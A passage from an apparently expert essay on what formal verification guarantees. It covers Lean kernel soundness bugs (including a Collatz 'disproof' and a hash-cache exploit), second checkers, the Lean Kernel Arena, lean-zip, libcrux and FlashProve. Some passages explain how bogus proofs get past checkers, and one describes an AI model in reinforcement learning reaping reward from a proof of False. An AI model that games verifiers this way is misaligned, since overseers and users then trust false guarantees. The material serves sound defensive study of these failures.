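The Fermat project also shows why the axioms have to be listed for the finished proof as a whole. Dozens of Claude agents had worked on a platform that checked each theorem separately and assumed that any theorems it cited were true. A "Proved" mark therefore meant only that a theorem followed from others. If two theorems had cited each other, both could have passed without either being established. When the platform marked the final theorem as proved, Claude told the team that this was still "pending the independent re-check", which would also look for such circular citations. The single build came two days later.

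Mistakes in the middle of such a proof need not make its conclusion wrong. The agents wrote several false intermediate statements, but a false statement has no valid proof, so these wasted time without endangering the result. The definitions that Claude introduced along the way could also be narrower than the usual ones, but Anthropic checked that Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which does not mention any of those definitions, follows from Claude's version.

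People still have to read the final statement and everything it refers to. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line in Lean, but that line depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes. If that definition were wrong, all 17 million lines could be valid and prove something else.

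A theorem about software usually refers to much more than a theorem about the zeta function does. The statement that a library never crashes, like those Claude proved for 123 open-source libraries, depends on a definition of the program and on models of the processor and operating system. Comparator would require these definitions to match, and somebody would have to read them. Few of them have been studied by generations of mathematicians, as the zeta function has.

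## Bugs in the proof checker

Auditors of a Lean proof can hold the statement fixed, list the axioms and replay the proof in a clean process, but they still rely on the kernel to check the proof correctly. If the kernel has a soundness bug, it can accept a false claim about a program even when the specification is correct and no assumptions have been added.

### Why proof assistants rely on a small kernel

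Most of a proof assistant's code is tactics, search tools and an editor, but bugs there are mostly harmless because only the kernel can mark a statement as proved. John Harrison, who wrote the proof assistant HOL Light, explains in slides for the ITP School (2023) that a theorem prover becomes much more reliable if its correctness depends on only a small amount of code.

Lean and Rocq get this from an approach named after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. The assistant writes out a complete proof, and a simpler program checks it. HOL Light and Isabelle follow LCF, a system that Robin Milner designed in the 1970s. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, describes LCF's method in *Why not just use Lean?* (2026). The kernel defines a special type of data, "theorem", and the only functions that can produce a theorem are the rules of the logic. One of these functions might take the theorems "A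 implies B" and "A" and return the theorem "B". A tactic can call the functions in any order, but it has no other way to make a theorem. A tactic with a bug will usually fail to produce a theorem, and it cannot produce a false one.

LCF does not need to store proofs, because its kernel checks each step as it happens. Paulson therefore considers Lean's stored proofs a waste of memory. But stored proofs are useful when the author of a proof may be dishonest, since anyone can export one and run it through an independently written checker.

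### What a proof of False would mean

In Lean, "False" is a proposition that has no proof. If a bug lets the kernel accept a proof of it anyway, every other statement can be proved too, including that a useless program meets its specification. Contradictory axioms have the same effect, but a list of the proof's axioms would not reveal a kernel bug.

A soundness bug does not make earlier proofs wrong. The proof of insertion sort is still valid if it never touches the faulty part of the kernel. But if the proof's author might have been looking for a bug, the kernel's acceptance is no longer good evidence, and the proof needs checking again with a repaired version. This takes little computation. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, Lean's official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib. If the proof fails the second time, the program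 was never verified, but its owner still has to find out whether the program is wrong.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with the help of AI, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no "sorry" and added no axioms. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. In a postmortem on 1 August, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained what had gone wrong. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the main passages.

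The fault was in how the kernel handled nested data types. For example, a tree can be defined as a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition is nested because "tree" occurs inside another type, "list". The kernel replaces "list of trees" with a new auxiliary type and checks the resulting simpler definition.

A container type can take an extra argument that appears in the type's name but in none of its values. The auxiliary type has no place for this argument, so it disappeared before the kernel had checked it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* reports that the argument in Kumar's file was a meaningless expression that reads a field of one record type from a record of an unrelated type. A correct kernel would have rejected it. Once the kernel had accepted a data type containing this expression, the rest of the file could use that type to prove False.

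The same definition in ordinary Lean code would have caused an error, because Lean's front end checks the label before passing the definition to the kernel. The file bypassed this check by using a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean builds a file, to send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura describes the bug as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

Nanoda did check the label, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression read a field from a record, nanoda did not verify the record type the expression named. One nonsensical expression passed both checkers because Lean's kernel never checked it and nanoda checked it only partly.

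On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers. They had a fix within an hour, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for that version, the bug could be exploited even with comparator, which runs the exported proof through the same kernel and so repeated the mistake.

Jeremy Chen had already found the bug in Nanoda, and its developers fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, attributes the timing to models having recently become good enough to find such bugs.

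The kernel bug was probably not new. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, the bug's entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected.

### Other soundness bugs in 2026

Soundness bugs are an old problem, and HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar have all had them. The developers of Agda, another proof assistant, use a GitHub label for reported proofs of False, and in early 2026 it covered 9 open and 74 closed issues. Lean had a better record for a long time, and nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version.

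That may have been partly because few people were looking. In January 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed SafeVerify, a tool similar to comparator. In March, Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The model got unequal help with the two systems, so the result is weak evidence about which kernel has more bugs. If the security catalogue is right that the Collatz bug was already present, the model also missed at least one bug in Lean.

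The seven Rocq bugs matter for software because Rocq checked Claude's proofs that 239 fuzz harnesses cannot crash. There is no sign that any of those proofs relied on a soundness bug, but they are too long for a reader to notice if one did.

By the summer, people were finding bugs in Lean's kernel much more often. Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 date the fix to 22 July, three days before Kumar published his file. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel and related code. Five of them fix definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug, and a sixth fixes a possible one:

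| Fault | Could a false proof get past comparator? |
|---|---|
| An unused argument in a nested data type went unchecked (the Collatz bug) | Yes |
| The kernel did not recognise that some types might be propositions | Yes |
| A definition with a hidden value could contain an undefined variable (Hulin's bug) | No |
| A similar check for undefined variables was missing (possible bug) | No |
| The module system had a soundness fault | No |
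| Names chosen by users could clash with names that the kernel generates | No |

"Yes" applies only when comparator uses Lean's own kernel alone. If the user has also switched on nanoda, a false proof would have to get past both. Some of the other faults can be exploited only by a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, and such a metaprogram would have easier ways to cheat anyway.

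This round of repairs missed at least one serious bug. To save time, the kernel keeps a record, or cache, of expressions it has found to be equal. If A equals B and B equals C, the cache treats A and C as equal too. This is normally safe, but in rare cases the kernel's equality test passes for A and B and for B and C, but fails for A and C. The cache could still treat A and C as equal, depending on their hashes, the short numerical fingerprints that the kernel uses to compare expressions quickly.

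Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a proof of False that exploits this. The kernel makes more than one pass over each new data type to work out its recursion rules. The proof used expressions chosen so that their hashes matched on one pass but not on another. As a result, the kernel treated one part of the data type as recursive on only one of those passes, and it produced a rule that supplied three arguments where four were needed.

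The faulty rule allowed the type of true-or-false values to count as a proposition. In Lean, any two proofs of the same proposition are equal, so "true" and "false" became equal, which implies the proposition False. Replaying the proof did not expose the error, because the official kernel derived the same broken rule each time. Nanoda rejected the proof, but rpylean, a checker in Python, accepted it. Lean's developers fixed the kernel by replacing the cache with one in which matching hashes cannot change the result of a comparison.

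Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three more soundness bugs. According to Lean's release notes, adversarial testing with AI found them. The notes also mention a series of extra defensive checks.

### A bogus proof that did not involve the kernel

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which Lean's editor showed the blue ticks that mark a finished proof. The company's write-up, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, explains that the kernel was not at fault, although this looked like another kernel bug.

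The mistake was in the compiled code for a function that extracts part of a string. If the requested part is one byte at an extremely high position, far past the end of the string, the function should return an empty string. Its logical definition in Lean does this, but the compiled version returned the whole original string.

The company's proof computes the same piece both ways. Ordinary evaluation in Lean shows that the piece is empty, but the tactic "native_decide", which runs the compiled code instead, shows that it is "a truly marvelous proof". Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

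The kernel accepted the compiled result only because "native_decide" adds that result as an axiom. "#print axioms" lists that axiom with "native_decide" in its name, so the usual audit would have shown that the proof relied on it.

Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the part that threatened memory safety about three hours after the report, and removed the remaining mismatch between the logic and the compiled code five days later.

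### How much a second checker adds

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a given bad proof with probability q. If a second checker has the same error rate and makes its errors independently, the chance that both accept the proof is q². For q = 1/1,000, that is one in a million. Without independence, the formula is

Pr(both accept) = q × Pr(second accepts, given that the first accepts)

and the last probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

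Shared code makes it more likely that checkers have the same bug. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a version of the Lean kernel written in Lean itself, also had the Collatz bug because Carneiro had carried over the official kernel's treatment of data types. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". Other checkers build on Nanoda, such as the one in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, an experimental copy with a shortcut for comparing proofs.

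Checkers with no code in common can still have the same mistakes. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, which introduced the arena on the Lean community's forum, Breitner (2026) noted that developers had little to guide them except the official kernel's behaviour. Nanoda, for instance, accepted theorems whose statements were not propositions. Nobody could use this to prove False, and it was unclear whether a checker had to reject such theorems or the official kernel just happened to. Bailey added the check the same day. But if the official kernel is the only specification, a developer who copies its behaviour faithfully will also copy its mistakes.

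A deliberate search can fool two checkers even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose someone can produce many variants of a proof that all fool the first checker. If each variant has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the second, about 3,000 variants give a 95% chance that at least one fools both. An AI model could generate that many in an afternoon and adjust each attempt based on the result of the last.

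The Collatz file needed even less luck. The first bug made Lean's kernel ignore whatever was in the unchecked position, so the file could have any expression there, including one that the old version of nanoda was known to accept because of the second bug.

The second checker was still useful. To fool both checkers, an attacker needs an unfixed bug in each at the same time. Nanoda's bug was already fixed when Kumar published his file, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. De Moura also concludes that a second checker is useful, as long as users keep both up to date. Nanoda also rejected the proof that exploited the official kernel's cache.

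When several checkers must agree, a mistake by any one of them can cause a valid proof to be rejected. In the arena's results from late November 2026, lean4lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs but also 7 of the 150 valid ones.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

The arena grew out of the need for more checkers and better ways to test them. It gives every checker the same exported proofs, some valid and some invalid. It ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and then by how long they take to check Mathlib. A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it doesn't support, and crashes and timeouts count as declining. For about 30 further tests, either verdict is acceptable.

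Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* is one of the easier invalid proofs to follow. A recursive function on whole numbers needs a value for 0 and a way to get from its value for n to its value for n + 1. The exported file includes a rule for computing such functions, and a checker should derive its own version of the rule and compare it with the file's. In this test, the file's rule is wrong and always returns the value for 0. A faulty checker might compare the file's rule with itself and accept it. It would then use the wrong rule for unknown numbers but correct built-in arithmetic for particular ones, and the contradiction between them gives a proof of False.

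*Lean4Lean* (2024), the paper that describes Carneiro's checker, explains why ordinary testing is a weak defence against soundness bugs. Tests are best at finding frequent, minor bugs. Soundness bugs are rare and tend to be in places that nobody tested because the developer never thought of the problem. The arena partly addresses this by making each known exploit a permanent test for every checker, so developers have to consider mistakes they might otherwise have missed. Its tests include the Collatz exploit and the one that used the cache.

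In February 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena had five checkers, and Breitner reported that writing the tests had already exposed problems in both of the serious external ones. He also offered a drink to anyone who could break a small kernel he had written. By late November the arena had 36 entries, in languages that included Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The fastest checked Mathlib in about a minute of processor time, so checking a proof with a second or third checker now takes little computing time.

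Twenty-seven of the 36 entries, including nanoda and version 4.35.0 of the official kernel, accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs. The other nine accepted between one and six each.

These mistakes were far from independent. Six entries, in five programming languages, accepted the same invalid proof, which concerns the rules for recursion on a nested data type. If each of the nine entries had made its mistakes on randomly chosen tests, the chance that six would fail the same test would be less than one in 100,000. Two pairs of entries have related names and probably share a design, which would explain only some of the overlap. Some parts of Lean's logic are harder to implement than others, and different programmers make mistakes in the same places, which is where an attacker would start.

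A perfect score is also weaker evidence of a checker's soundness than it seems. The tests are public, so developers can adjust a checker until it passes them all, and most of the invalid proofs test for faults that somebody has already thought of. The official kernel rejects all 97 partly because its developers have fixed it each time someone found a bug.

### How much belongs in the kernel

Another response is to give the kernel less to do. HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines long and leaves nearly everything else to code outside it. Lean's kernel is much larger because it handles recursive data types, runs recursive functions and has built-in arithmetic.

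After the Collatz case, Paulson discussed this question in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. The bug was in the code for nested data types, which HOL Light and Isabelle keep outside their kernels. They build such types from simpler logical parts, and the kernel checks every step of the construction. A missing check in the construction code may lead to an error message or a useless data type, but it cannot lead to a proof of False.

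The larger kernels of Lean and Rocq can settle a statement by running a calculation, where a minimal kernel would need a long chain of logical steps. They also let people write programs and prove things about them in the same language, which is convenient for verified software. But each independent checker must correctly implement every feature in the kernel. The bugs that kept appearing in 2026 were often in the code for nested data types and recursion.

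A small kernel is also easier to prove correct. Researchers have built a verified implementation of HOL Light's kernel. Carneiro aims to do the same for Lean with lean4lean, but there is much more to verify.

Even a small kernel can have bugs. Paulson notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and says that for all he knows, a monstrous new one will turn up tomorrow. He puts more weight on proofs that people can read, and says that AI can easily translate a readable proof from one proof assistant to another. A proof that relied on a bug in Lean's handling of data types would be unlikely to work in Isabelle, whose logic is different. Translation would therefore be a more independent check than a second Lean kernel, but it could introduce mistakes, and nobody is likely to read 17 million lines in either system.

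### Can proof checkers withstand an adversary?

Months before the Collatz case, some specialists in formal verification argued that proof assistants are not robust against adversaries, including models rewarded for every accepted proof. The specialists had no example of a model exploiting an obscure soundness bug, but they expected this to become more likely as models improved.

Others replied that Lean had not been built to resist attack, and that nothing fundamental prevented its developers from making it much harder to exploit if they made that a priority. De Moura similarly argued in March 2026 that prompt bug fixes and a diverse set of checkers make a proof assistant trustworthy.

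The rest of the year supported parts of both arguments. Lean's developers repaired the Collatz bug within an hour of hearing about it and have since added many defensive checks. AI models helped people find several of the bugs, which those people then reported. But a fast repair limits the damage only once a bug is public. Although Kumar published his file, someone who wanted to pass off faulty software as verified would have kept quiet about the bug, which had probably existed for a long time.

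The harm from a checker bug depends on how people use the checker. A reviewer with one important proof can run it through ten checkers, keep the file, and run it again a year later, when developers have fixed more bugs. But if a reinforcement learning run relies on one version of one checker and the model finds a proof of False, the model earns the full reward each time it uses that proof. Fixing the bug a week later does not undo what the model has learned.

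## Code that the proof does not cover

Even if the checker has no bugs and the proof has no gaps, the theorem is about M, a logical model of the program. The computer runs machine code from a compiler, and that code relies on a runtime library, an operating system and often some other code that nobody has verified. If R(x) is what the user actually gets for the input x, the theorem applies to the running program only if

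R(x) = M(x)

for every valid input x. A fault in any layer between the model and the user can break this equation without affecting the proof.

lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved in early 2026, has the usual layers:

| Layer | What it does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's compiler | Turns Lean functions into C | The C code computes something else |
| C compiler | Turns the C into machine code | It reverses a comparison |
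| Lean's runtime library | Allocates memory and reads files | It allocates too little memory |
| Operating system | Opens files and folders | Another program swaps a folder between two steps |
| Processor | Executes the machine code | A hardware fault changes a result |
| Archive reader | Unpacks ZIP files and calls the verified code | It believes a false file size |

The README of kim-em's *lean-zip* lists a known limitation in how the library extracts archives. The library creates a folder and then writes files into it. Between the two steps, an attacker on the same computer could replace the folder with a link to somewhere else. Preventing this requires operating-system calls that Lean's standard library does not offer.

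### A theorem that a useless compressor satisfies

The original zlib is a C library that countless systems use to compress data. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Claude converted it to Lean with little human guidance. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. The main one covers any data d smaller than 1 GB and any compression level k:

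decompress(compress(d, k)) = d

Compressing such data and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original. The 1 GB limit exists because Claude's proof needed an upper bound on the number of steps, not because of anything in compression itself. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed the limit.

This round-trip theorem does not require the library to compress anything. Suppose "compress" returns its input unchanged, and so does "decompress". Then

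decompress(compress(d, k)) = decompress(d) = d

and the theorem holds for every d, although the library never saves a byte. A "compressor" that added a thousand zeros to every file would also satisfy it, as long as the decompressor removed them.

Claude also proved round trips for gzip and for raw DEFLATE, the compressed format inside both zlib and gzip files. A library that left its input unchanged would satisfy these too. Work had begun on a faster version with a proof that it gives the same results as the readable one. That proof extends the round-trip guarantee to the faster code but adds no new requirements for the results.

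In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes reports that other proofs cover components such as the checksum and Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes. A library that did nothing would not contain these components, so the theorems together establish more than the round-trip theorem does alone. But neither kirancodes nor de Moura describes a theorem that limits the output's size or relates the output to the written DEFLATE standard.

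A limit on compressed size would be hard to state. No lossless compressor can shorten every input, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two inputs would share an output. People care how well a compressor does on typical files, which takes a few seconds to measure.

A theorem about the format is more practical. Senjak (2018) wrote a formal specification of DEFLATE in Rocq. Nobody can prove that such a specification matches an English standard, so Senjak tested it on the Canterbury Corpus, a collection of files for comparing compressors. This specification would rule out the library that does nothing, because its output is generally not valid DEFLATE. But DEFLATE allows blocks of uncompressed data, so a compressor that only added the required headers would satisfy both the format specification and the round trip.

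Proofs about the details of a format now take little work. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decoder written in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The written standard explains how to build a decoding table and includes three sample tables. The post uses the samples to test the function that builds the table, and it also reports that language models proved four properties of every table the function could build. One is that each symbol gets the number of entries that its probability calls for. The models took about 20 minutes, but they had to change the function to make the proofs easier.

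The main evidence that lean-zip's files work with other programs is that it passed zlib's tests. De Moura writes that this confirmed lean-zip and zlib behave the same, but a finite set of tests can't establish that.

Developers also need to know which code they are calling. The theorem is about the function "ZlibEncode.compress". In March 2026, the README described the package as bindings to the C library, and its examples called "Zlib.compress". Someone who copied those examples would apparently have run unverified C.

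### 105.8 million runs

In April 2026, kirancodes had Claude look for faults in lean-zip by fuzzing. The blogger first removed the C bindings, so that only Lean code remained. The blogger then removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might have given up early if it had known that the code was verified.

Claude ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library, including gzip decompression and ZIP extraction. It also wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known faults in zlib. In about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times while other tools checked for invalid memory accesses. They found four inputs that caused crashes. The crashes came from two bugs, both outside the verified code.

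The fuzzers found no memory faults in the C code that Lean generated. The original library still has such faults after decades of use. zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists changes since version 1.3.2, including repairs to a function that could write past the end of a buffer and another that could read outside the permitted memory.

The round-trip theorem only partly explains the absence of memory faults in lean-zip's own code. It covers data that lean-zip's compressor produced, whereas fuzzers mostly supply damaged files. Lean itself prevents many memory faults, even when no one has stated a theorem about the program. ImperialViolet's decoder, for example, could read the first byte of a block only because its code included a short proof that the block was not empty. lean-zip's archive reader had no memory faults of its own, even though no theorems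 covered it.

The archive reader did crash, however. A ZIP file records the compressed size of each item in it, and the reader tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file that listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary "unzip" program checks the number before allocating memory.

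### How 24 + n became 23

The other bug was in Lean's runtime library, which is written in C++ and which every Lean program uses. The runtime stores each array of bytes behind a 24-byte header, so an array with room for n bytes needs 24 + n bytes of memory. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which go up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then start again from 0. If n is the largest possible number, the sum is

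24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23

which wraps round to 23. The runtime therefore sets aside about 23 bytes, less than the header alone needs, and then reads up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from a file into that space. Everything that does not fit overwrites other parts of the program's memory. In practice, the overrun stops at the end of the file.

The same ZIP field can trigger both bugs. If the field gives a size of several exabytes, the sum does not wrap and the program runs out of memory. A size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes makes the sum wrap, so the program writes outside its buffer. One comparison in the archive reader would have blocked both attacks.

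Only the 24 largest values of n make the sum wrap. A random 64-bit number has less than one chance in 700 quadrillion of being among them, so ordinary use is very unlikely to reveal the fault. But an attacker can choose the largest value by setting all eight bytes of the size field to 255.

No proof about lean-zip could have exposed this bug, because whole numbers in Lean's logic have no upper limit and the C++ function is not part of the logic. The bug lets a program with a valid proof corrupt its own memory, but unlike a kernel bug, it does not let anyone prove a false statement. According to kirancodes, it affected every version of Lean 4 up to at least 11 April 2026, and a fix was awaiting approval. A program was at risk only if an outsider could make it request an array of almost exactly the maximum size.

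### Earlier studies of verified software

Researchers found a similar pattern in 2011 when they tested CompCert, the C compiler with a correctness proof. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong. According to kirancodes's summary, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization passes but some in its unverified front end. The front end processes the source code before the optimizer does, so a mistake there gives the verified passes the wrong program.

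A 2017 study examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. It found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols. Most were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk.

Some of the faults were in specifications, and the clearest example is in IronFleet, one of the systems. When a client gets no reply, it sends its request again in case the first copy was lost. If only the reply was lost, the server receives the same request twice and has to recognize the duplicate. Otherwise, a request to add 1 to a counter adds 2. The researchers wrote a patch that removed this safeguard, and the patched program still passed verification because the specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once.

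### The dispute over libcrux

In February 2026, two companies argued publicly about how much "formally verified" should mean for a library that is only partly verified. Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust. It includes ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Cryspen's developers use a tool called hax to translate the Rust code into F*, where they prove properties of the code. *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) describes using this method to prove that the code never stops with an error and that it computes the right results.

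On 5 February, another cryptography company, Symbolic Software, published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries. With one that somebody else had reported in November 2025, this made six. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* lists them all, including these three:

- On some processors, libcrux produced wrong cryptographic results. A fallback for a special processor instruction contained a mistake.
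- A library called hpke-rs numbered encrypted messages with a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter silently wrapped round to 0 and the library reused values that must never occur twice with the same key. With one common encryption method, an attacker could then forge messages.
- A single malformed message could crash a program. The code to handle the error properly was there, but someone had commented it out.

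Symbolic Software also objected to how Cryspen disclosed the processor fault. The official advisory named an internal component rather than the library that developers install. Symbolic Software (2026) calls this "technically accurate and practically misleading", because automatic tools were less likely to warn the people affected.

Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that verified libraries can still have bugs and that not all of libcrux is verified yet, though many core modules of ML-KEM and the signature code are. Users also have to trust F*, hax, the Rust compiler and the system libraries. He took the blame for the processor fault, which his tests had missed because his modern Arm computers never ran the fallback. He said another of the bugs was in an unverified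 wrapper and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

To support this, he cited nine years of experience with HACL*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly code from verified F* code, along with 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. The connecting code is about 1.3% of the total, yet users found bugs there more often than anywhere else. The developers also had to correct the formal specifications twice.

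Symbolic Software complains that the reply left out four of the six vulnerabilities, including the reused values. It also says that Cryspen blocked its account and rejected its fixes, then adopted them a few days later. Bhargavan asks reviewers to work constructively with Cryspen and be patient while it investigates.

### Correct code with a wrong specification

On the same day as Bhargavan's reply, Symbolic Software reported three faults in the proofs themselves. Two are errors in the formal specification of ML-KEM. To save space, ML-KEM rounds some numbers to d bits and later expands them again. For a stored number x, the standard requires 3329x / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor and then rounding down:

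⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Cryspen's specification had

⌊(3329x + 1664) / 2ᵈ⌋

The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down. It belongs in the opposite calculation, which divides by 3329, and someone had apparently copied it from there. For d = 1 and x = 0, the right answer is 0, but the specification gives 832.

Symbolic Software claims that the two formulas disagree on every input when d is 1, 4, 5, 10 or 11. This is true for the first four values. For d = 11, they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and both correctly give 0 for x = 0.

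The other specification error is in encryption. ML-KEM stores polynomials in two forms, much as a sound can be stored as a waveform or a list of frequencies. The specification adds polynomials in different forms without first converting them to the same one, so the sum is meaningless.

According to Symbolic Software, the running code was right in both places, so trying to prove that it met the specification should have failed and exposed the errors in the specification. That did not happen, because the build settings made F* admit the relevant module without checking its proofs.

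The third fault is a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, all fit in a single bit. F* never checked this either, because the module was on a list of slow modules that the build skipped by default. Cryspen's status page listed the module as fully verified, but a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax".

Bhargavan writes that Cryspen reverifies all the code before accepting any change. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no configuration that turned on the slow proofs. Both statements could be true of the same build, because a build that admits a module reports success every time without checking that module.

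The three faults show that F* had not verified some of the code that Cryspen's documentation called verified. They do not directly refute Bhargavan's statement about the verified code, because none of them is a mistake in running code. Symbolic Software's *Two WalletConnect Sign-In Bugs, Found with Verifpal* lists three later findings in libcrux's digital signature code. One of these does affect running code, because a wrong constant meant that a check on incoming signatures could never reject anything.

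Cryspen had stated some limits before the dispute. In his slides for *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, an OpenSSL conference talk, Bhargavan warns that checking the Rust source does not prevent a compiler from introducing leaks of secret data. But in the same slides he describes libcrux's versions of ML-KEM and the signature method as "formally verified", without saying which parts.

### Three versions of FlashProve

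FlashProve, which Anthropic released with several collaborators in November 2026, shows how developers can be open about such gaps from the start. It lets a company prove which AI model wrote a reply. The company publishes a fingerprint of the model and attaches a cryptographic proof, a file of about 19 MB, to each reply. A program called a verifier then checks the proof against the fingerprint. The logical proofs are separate. They are for a set of theorems in Lean, including one that the method is sound, meaning that a company cannot pass off another model's reply as coming from the fingerprinted model.

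FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and its developers do not guarantee that the three agree, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A person has to read the Lean statements to check whether they match the paper, and the developers provide a visual tool to help.

The code includes a fast verifier in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean. The theorems cover only the Lean version. The program that creates the proofs has no formal guarantee either, but this matters less for soundness because a correct verifier rejects the result if the program makes a mistake. The missing guarantee could matter for secrecy, though. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to create a proof might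 reveal something about the model's private weights.

The AI model in the theorem also differs from the one companies normally run. FlashProve's version uses only whole numbers, while ordinary AI services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test of 192 replies from a conventional system, none of which matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. An honest company that proved its replies this way would have to generate them with the whole-number version too.

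### Proving the compiled code

The most thorough way to close the gap is to prove that R(x) = M(x). A verified compiler comes with a proof that its output behaves like the source program, and the two proofs combine:

- For every valid x, the model's output M(x) satisfies the postcondition.
- For every valid x, the compiled program returns M(x).
- Therefore, for every valid x, the compiled program's output satisfies the postcondition.

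Carlsson and Rönning (2022) took this approach in *A Deflate-like compressor in HOL*. They set out to prove that their compressor is reversible and to compile it with CakeML, a verified compiler, so that the guarantee would also cover the binary. A compiler bug like the ones in the table above would then make one of the proofs fail.

The alternative is to prove a property of the machine code directly, as Claude did when it proved that 123 open-source libraries do not crash. zkSecurity, a security company, describes a small example in which code adds two 256-bit numbers, a and b, on a processor whose registers are too small to hold them. The theorem covers each carry from one piece of the sum to the next, and states that the sum a + b replaces the second number in memory. The proof takes about 20 lines.

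Proving that machine code matches a whole Lean function is harder. ImperialViolet tried this for hand-optimized Arm code, using Amazon Web Services' formal model of the processor. The method worked for tiny functions, but neither the author nor several language models could extend it to larger ones. If they had, a language model could have rewritten any slow function in assembly without changing its results. One small example that came with the processor model needed more memory than the author's computer had.

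This matters largely because of speed. The author's Zstandard decoder ran ten times slower than the standard one, and developers who need fast code usually write it in a language like C or C++, where the proof does not cover it.

### Testing the model against the code

When a proof would take too much work, developers can run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. FlashProve's two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

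However, a forger can search for unusual proofs and needs only one that the C++ verifier wrongly accepts. Such mistakes are common in similar software. OtterSec's *Unfaithful claims* describes how the security company made six systems accept proofs of false claims. The slow Lean verifier is therefore worth keeping, even though people will rarely use it, because anyone who doubts a reply can use it to recheck the proof. That check still relies on Lean's compiler and runtime.

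Testing code against a specification can also expose faults in the libraries that verified code relies on. Cryspen wrote formal specifications for parts of Rust's standard library, and testing the library against them revealed bugs in the code for instructions that process several numbers at once. The faulty fallback in libcrux was the same kind of low-level code.

### Listing what the proof takes on trust

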